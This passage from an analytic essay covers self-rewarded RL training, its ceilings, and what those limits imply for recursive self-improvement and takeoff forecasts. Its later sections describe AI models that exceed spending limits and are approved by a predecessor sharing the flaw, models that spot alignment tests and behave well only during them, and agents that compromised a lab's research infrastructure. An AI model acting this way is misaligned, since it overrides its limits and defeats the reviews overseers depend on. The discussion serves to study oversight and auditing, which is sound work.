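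Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much the probability of each word can change in one update. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, but a word at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, but clipping holds back the upward pushes on rare words more than those on common words, so the model drifts toward what it already tends to write. One of this Qwen model's tendencies was to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to help.

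Others suspect that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, notes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. In a replication by *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards and wrong majority answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score but had little effect on Llama or made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

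*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of contamination because its own training data is not among the published sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This argument holds only if the published list is complete. A third explanation in *Checking the Checkers* is that strong models benefit whatever their family and that the clipping effect is too small to matter. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

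Part of the gain may also be an artefact of a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the untrained model scored much lower with Qwen's official chat format. If training teaches the model to cope with an unfamiliar format, its accuracy goes up even though its mathematics hasn't improved.

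Random rewards can still serve as a control, because they give a rough idea of how much a model can gain without any information about which answers are right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on meaningless strings. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Apparently the instruction alone can prompt useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce.

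### Why matching true answers doesn't remove the ceiling

Several label-free runs have matched or beaten runs with true answers, but this does not show that the lack of labels no longer limits them. In the first table, the two kinds of training end differently only because of the 20 problems on which the right answer appears but is not the most common. On a test with 90 problems at 0.8 and ten at zero, both would reach a ceiling of 90%. A match on that test would show that it contains few problems on which votes mislead.

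Training with true answers can also be a weak baseline. In Yang and colleagues' Co-RL experiments on models that read images, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one data set with true answers raised its average from 51.9% to only 52.5%, while joint training without labels raised it to 54.4%. On the same data, InternVL3.5-8B started at 71.4% and ended between 73.0% and 73.2%, whether it trained on true answers, its own votes or a partner's votes. When every method adds less than two points, similar final scores give little information about where any of them would stop.

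In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO experiment, a comparison at step 400 would have shown no sign of the label-free run's later decline. Stronger evidence against a predicted stopping point would be a label-free run that kept pace with a labelled run for thousands of steps on problems where most of the model's first votes were wrong, and that clearly beat a run with random rewards.

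## What the limits imply for arguments about rapid AI takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. Label-free training, in which a model trains on its own judgements, is only one of the ways AI could improve AI, and the usual argument for a rapid takeoff doesn't depend on it. So even if models trained this way soon stop improving, that wouldn't rule out a takeoff.

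### The argument and its four premises

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, would lead to an "intelligence explosion." Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines.

A more recent version comes from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They ask what would happen if AI systems could do all of the research that goes into AI. Even with a fixed stock of computer chips, these systems could look for better training methods, network designs and data, and each discovery would make them better at finding the next. For this to produce faster and faster progress, four things have to be true:

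1. AI can do the work of improving AI.
2. It can tell which changes are improvements.
3. Each improvement speeds up later research by enough to outrun diminishing returns.
4. Computing power and the time that experiments take don't hold the process back.

### Returns to research effort

Eth and Davidson turn the third premise into a condition on $r$, the returns to research effort. $r$ is the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. They count software as doubled when AI systems can do as much research as twice as many copies of the old systems could.

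Suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware. Each doubling of software then doubles the research workforce, but the next doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

If $r$ is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before. If $r$ is below 1, each is slower.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first doubling takes two papers, so it takes two months. If the second takes six papers, the two researchers who now fit on the same hardware need three months, so progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half. If that pattern continued, the doublings would get shorter so quickly that software would become infinitely good after eight months, though in reality progress would run into physical limits first.

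The next table starts from a doubling time of 30 days, which Eth and Davidson use for illustration:

| Returns to research effort ($r$) | Length of the first five doublings, in days |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

Even with returns of $r=0.7$, software improves 32-fold in the first 300 days. Returns below 1 therefore rule out ever-faster progress, but they still allow a year of extremely fast progress.

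Eth and Davidson estimate $r$ by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. If software doubled twice while the number of researchers doubled once, $r$ would be 2. They conclude that $r$ is probably above 1, meaning that software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown.

The main difficulty is that computing power for experiments grew over the same years. If that growth produced half of the progress in this example, $r$ for research effort alone would be only 1. Eth and Davidson accept that fixed computing power would limit the number of experiments, and that training each new generation of models could take months. They reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient before and could do so again. A later model by Davidson and Houlden adds two more constraints on progress: how far software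 can still improve, and the diminishing returns from having more researchers work in parallel.

### Where a co-training ceiling enters

A ceiling on label-free training bears mainly on the second premise. It has little to do with whether a model can write good code, and nothing to do with how many chips a company owns. The ceiling matters because research produces many proposed changes, most of which don't help. An AI system that picks among them by its own judgement, or by agreement with a copy of itself, will keep the bad changes that look good because of its shared mistakes.

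Suppose an AI system proposes 100 changes to a training program, of which 10 help and 90 harm, and each harmful change hurts as much as a helpful one helps. The system's check accepts 80% of the helpful changes and 10% of the harmful ones. The check is right 89% of the time, but it keeps eight helpful changes and nine harmful ones, so the program gets slightly worse. A second check would leave about six helpful changes and one harmful one if the errors are random, but all nine harmful changes would stay if it repeats the first check's mistakes.

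Changes that only waste effort are less serious. If half of all research effort goes into changes that look useful but do nothing, every doubling takes twice as long, but each one is still shorter than the last if $r$ is above 1.

The outcome can change if judging gets harder as models improve. In the faster of Eth and Davidson's two examples, each doubling takes 75% as long as the last. If the useful share of research also fell by 30% with each doubling, successive doublings would take 2, 2.1 and 2.3 months, so progress would gradually slow instead of accelerating. Song and colleagues saw such a decline on a small scale, when the benefit of a model's checks on its own answers nearly vanished within three rounds of training.

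This also makes it risky to apply past values of $r$ to automated research. Those values come from a period when people chose the changes and experiments tested them. AI researchers that chose less well would have lower returns, even if they wrote code just as quickly.

### "Closed-loop training saturates, so there will be no takeoff"

This inference fails because AI researchers can test a model's ideas by experiment. Suppose a model predicts with high confidence that a new way of adjusting the learning rate will improve training. Engineers can train a small model with the change and measure how well it predicts text it wasn't trained on. If the idea is bad, the small model's predictions will be worse, no matter how many copies of the first model predicted an improvement.

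AI researchers have an unusual advantage because they study programs that they can run, change and run again. Each run gives them information that a model couldn't, in practice, have worked out by thinking. None of the majority-vote experiments had a comparable source of information during training.

Some of the original worry remains, though. If agents try 1,000 useless changes and the test passes 1% of them by luck, ten will look like improvements. A fresh test will expose most of those, but only if somebody has the resources to run it. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and testing it at full size can take months, so a company has to rely on judgement again.

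### "Models train themselves, so takeoff is near"

The opposite inference fails if the gains come from sharpening. Label-free training can teach a model to give in one attempt the answers that used to take a vote among 64. On those questions it then needs a 64th of the computing power, a very large gain that equals six doublings of software in Eth and Davidson's terms. But voting again adds almost nothing, because the model already gives its majority answer every time. This saving may leave more computing power for other research, but that research then has to find the next improvement.

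The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for gains that strengthen a system's capacity to produce further gains, so repeated optimization alone doesn't qualify. On this account, existing systems can keep useful changes, and in limited settings they get better at producing the next ones, but the studies do not yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. The survey names feedback quality and independent validation among the central constraints, as in the second premise. It covers published research, so companies' internal systems may be further ahead.

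A direct test for the stronger kind of improvement is to give the original model and the improved one the same budget, have each produce the next update, and compare which update is better. The self-rewriting experiment by Fan and colleagues couldn't test this because all eight sessions started from the original weights.

The term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion because companies use it differently. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some apply it to any AI contribution to better models, and others only to a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in the article that AI has contributed in the weaker sense for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next.

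### How much AI research AI already does

The best evidence for the first premise comes from companies that measure AI's part in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. Experiments per researcher were at a record high, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

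People still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People also often had to steer the agents, intervening at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

In November, OpenAI published a sequel under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

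These results are impressive, but the problems described earlier could affect part of the measurement. For the September figures, an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the classifier and the agents share a misconception, some failures will count as successes. The omitted tasks probably also include many that are hard to check.

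Figures on code volume need even more care. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, at the AI evaluation organization METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher could do. METR's *Notes*, which include Kwa's estimate, also report that roughly half of the code changes that passed the tests in a popular benchmark were not good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept.

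AI can also speed up work without increasing its value by the same amount. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of AI users, because people often use AI for extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. A researcher who makes 20 charts in the time two used to take is ten times faster, but the research gains nothing if only two charts were needed. Asking staff how much AI helps is also unreliable. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

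### Has progress sped up?

More code and more experiments don't guarantee better models, so it helps to measure the models directly. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic doing this, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

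METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without AI, so AI made progress about 60% faster. If the pace started at 1.4 instead, AI made progress about 30% faster. Either would be a large effect for a technology that contributed little to research a few years earlier, though not yet an explosion.

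Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public figures also come mainly from tasks with clear answers, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it's unclear how far they apply to more complex work.

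AI assistance was probably not the only cause of the speedup. The research group Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning and gave models more computing power to answer with. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure comes from a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on that setting. METR also thinks factors other than AI assistance contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

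All this is good evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence about the third premise. We would expect the pace of progress to jump whenever AI adds a lot of labour, and Eth and Davidson's scenario with $r=0.7$ also starts with such a jump, then slows down. To show that $r$ is above 1, we would need to see successive doublings get shorter without help from growing computing power.

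### Which research choices have quick tests

AI research contains many kinds of decision, and some are far easier to check than others:

| Choice | How to test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Make a training program faster | Time it and compare the outputs | Rare errors |
| Change the learning algorithm | Train a small model | Effects that appear only in large models |
| Add a new source of training data | Train a model and run benchmarks | Skills that the benchmarks don't cover |
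| Give up on a failing project | Continue for several more months | Whether a different approach would have worked |
| Choose the next research question | Wait for the results | Better questions that nobody tried |

The first two rows suit automated research well. The last two depend heavily on judgement, where current agents seem weak. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study that gave agents research questions from papers submitted to a 2026 conference but not yet published. The human researchers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question. They also kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

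Agents can still do badly on tasks that are quick to test. OpenAI's agents failed most often on code for running finished models, which is fairly easy to test because engineers can measure its speed and compare its outputs. A quick test makes it easier to find out whether an attempt worked and to train on the result, but the task itself can still be hard.

Existing benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of public models are getting harder to measure, and METR notes in its assessment that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. When a company's models all pass every quick test, the company has weaker evidence for choosing among them.

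### Can experiments replace judgement?

People who expect a fast takeoff can reasonably reply that an AI system doesn't need to judge which ideas will work if it can run enough experiments. Suppose one in five of a human expert's ideas succeeds, but only one in a hundred of an AI system's. An expert who can test ten ideas finds two good ones, while an AI system that can test a thousand finds ten. The results can also serve as training data to improve the system's judgement, and a large company already has records of thousands of past experiments to start from.

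They can also point to the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. The article quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. ABC News reports that, according to Anthropic's figures from September, Claude was already leading 26% of the company's model research. "Leading" here means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, though still under human supervision.

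Sceptics can reply that the thousand ideas may not be very different. Salvaggio argues that recursive improvement needs varied input, whereas today's teams of agents are usually copies of one model. We saw that 64 correlated votes can carry as much information as two independent ones, and the same may be true of research ideas, since adding copies doesn't help if they all overlook the same possibility.

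The largest training runs are also so expensive that a company can do only a few of them, compared with thousands of small experiments. A model therefore has very few examples from which to learn how to make the biggest decisions. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and says that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. METR's assessment also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

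I find neither reply decisive, because each concerns a different part of the work.

 Cheap experiments can make up for poor judgement about small changes, while the largest decisions still depend on it.

A large speedup doesn't require full automation, though. If people make the hard choices and these take 20% of a project's time, doing everything else instantly would make research five times as fast. Eth and Davidson expect human researchers to move to whatever AI does worst, so that once AI can do 95% of the tasks, the other 5% get 20 times as much human effort. That would help with work that people can divide among themselves, but 20 people don't choose a research direction 20 times as fast as one person.

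### Forecasts for different kinds of work

If AI does come to do most research work, progress should be fastest where checks are cheap. The table uses invented numbers for three projects in which AI makes the thinking 100 times faster but leaves the checking as slow as before:

| Project | Thinking | Checking | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a program faster | 10 hours | 6 minutes | About 50 times |
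| Improve a training method | 40 hours | 40 hours | About 2 times |
| Develop a new alloy | 40 hours | 400 hours | About 1.1 times |

Running many checks at once would raise the lower figures, but only where one test doesn't depend on the result of another.

This suggests a different forecast for each kind of work:

- In mathematics and much of programming, AI could improve very quickly, even with little human help. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematics papers fit this forecast.
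- In AI research, progress should be fast as long as small experiments predict what happens in large models. If they stop doing so, the pace will depend on how many large training runs a company can afford.
- In laboratory science, AI may soon propose far more ideas than anyone can test. Progress would then depend on building faster laboratories or better simulators.
- In work such as long-term policy, where reliable feedback takes years, AI should improve more slowly. Scores could still rise quickly if another model does the grading, but we shouldn't take those scores as evidence of better work.

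The forecasts would be wrong if skills transfer well from one kind of work to another. A model that learns from mathematics to look for counterexamples might also get better at finding weak points in a policy. He et al. found transfer between mathematics problems in small models, but those problems are much more alike than mathematics and policy are. One way to test for broader transfer is to have models make long-term predictions now and grade the predictions when the outcomes are known.

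For AI research, one useful sign would be a steady fall in the share of long tasks that need human intervention. Another would be agents that abandon bad projects earlier than human researchers do. Higher scores on automatically gradable tests would be weaker evidence, because we expect those to rise anyway.

### When a model evaluates its successor

The second premise is about telling which changes make a model more capable, but a developer also needs to know whether the new model has acceptable values. External checks on values are much scarcer. For example, a model with a dangerous goal may write excellent code and pass every test that would catch bad code.

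Suppose a company uses its current model to review the next one. The two were trained on much of the same text, and the current model may have helped design the new one's training. Both treat restrictions as optional when they interfere with an important task. In a test, the new model exceeds its spending limit to finish a job on time. The current model reviews the record, rates this decision as sensible and approves the new model. If its verdict is also used as a reward, training will strengthen this shared flaw.

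A second reviewer helps less when its errors are correlated with the first's. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of serious flaws. If their errors are independent, 1% of the flaws get past both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. Over ten generations of models with one serious flaw in each, the chance that at least one flaw gets past both reviewers is about 10% with independent errors and 43% with correlated ones. A rapid takeoff would fit those ten generations into a short period, leaving people less time to notice what the reviewers had missed.

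Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model could recognize a safety test and behave well only during it. METR's *Notes* describe a comparison of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) with 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the situation looked fake or like a trap.

A ceiling on self-evaluation is not necessarily reassuring, because it may limit how well AI systems can check one another's values while doing little to slow capabilities research, where experiments supply outside evidence. OpenAI wrote in September that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement and can't assume safety work will keep pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist called at the same time for a voluntary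 slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI also hopes that automated researchers will help solve the safety problem, and some of that work has external checks, such as records of what agents did. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it later restricted work on one powerful model, other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. Holding back one model for a safety review may therefore do little to slow a company's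 overall research.

Developers can also test the reviewer by training flaws into some models and seeing whether it finds them. Because the developers know where the flaws are, this works like an audit with trusted answers. If the reviewer finds 18 of 20, its true detection rate for flaws of that kind is probably between 68% and 99%. It may be much worse at finding a flaw that neither it nor the developers would recognize as one.
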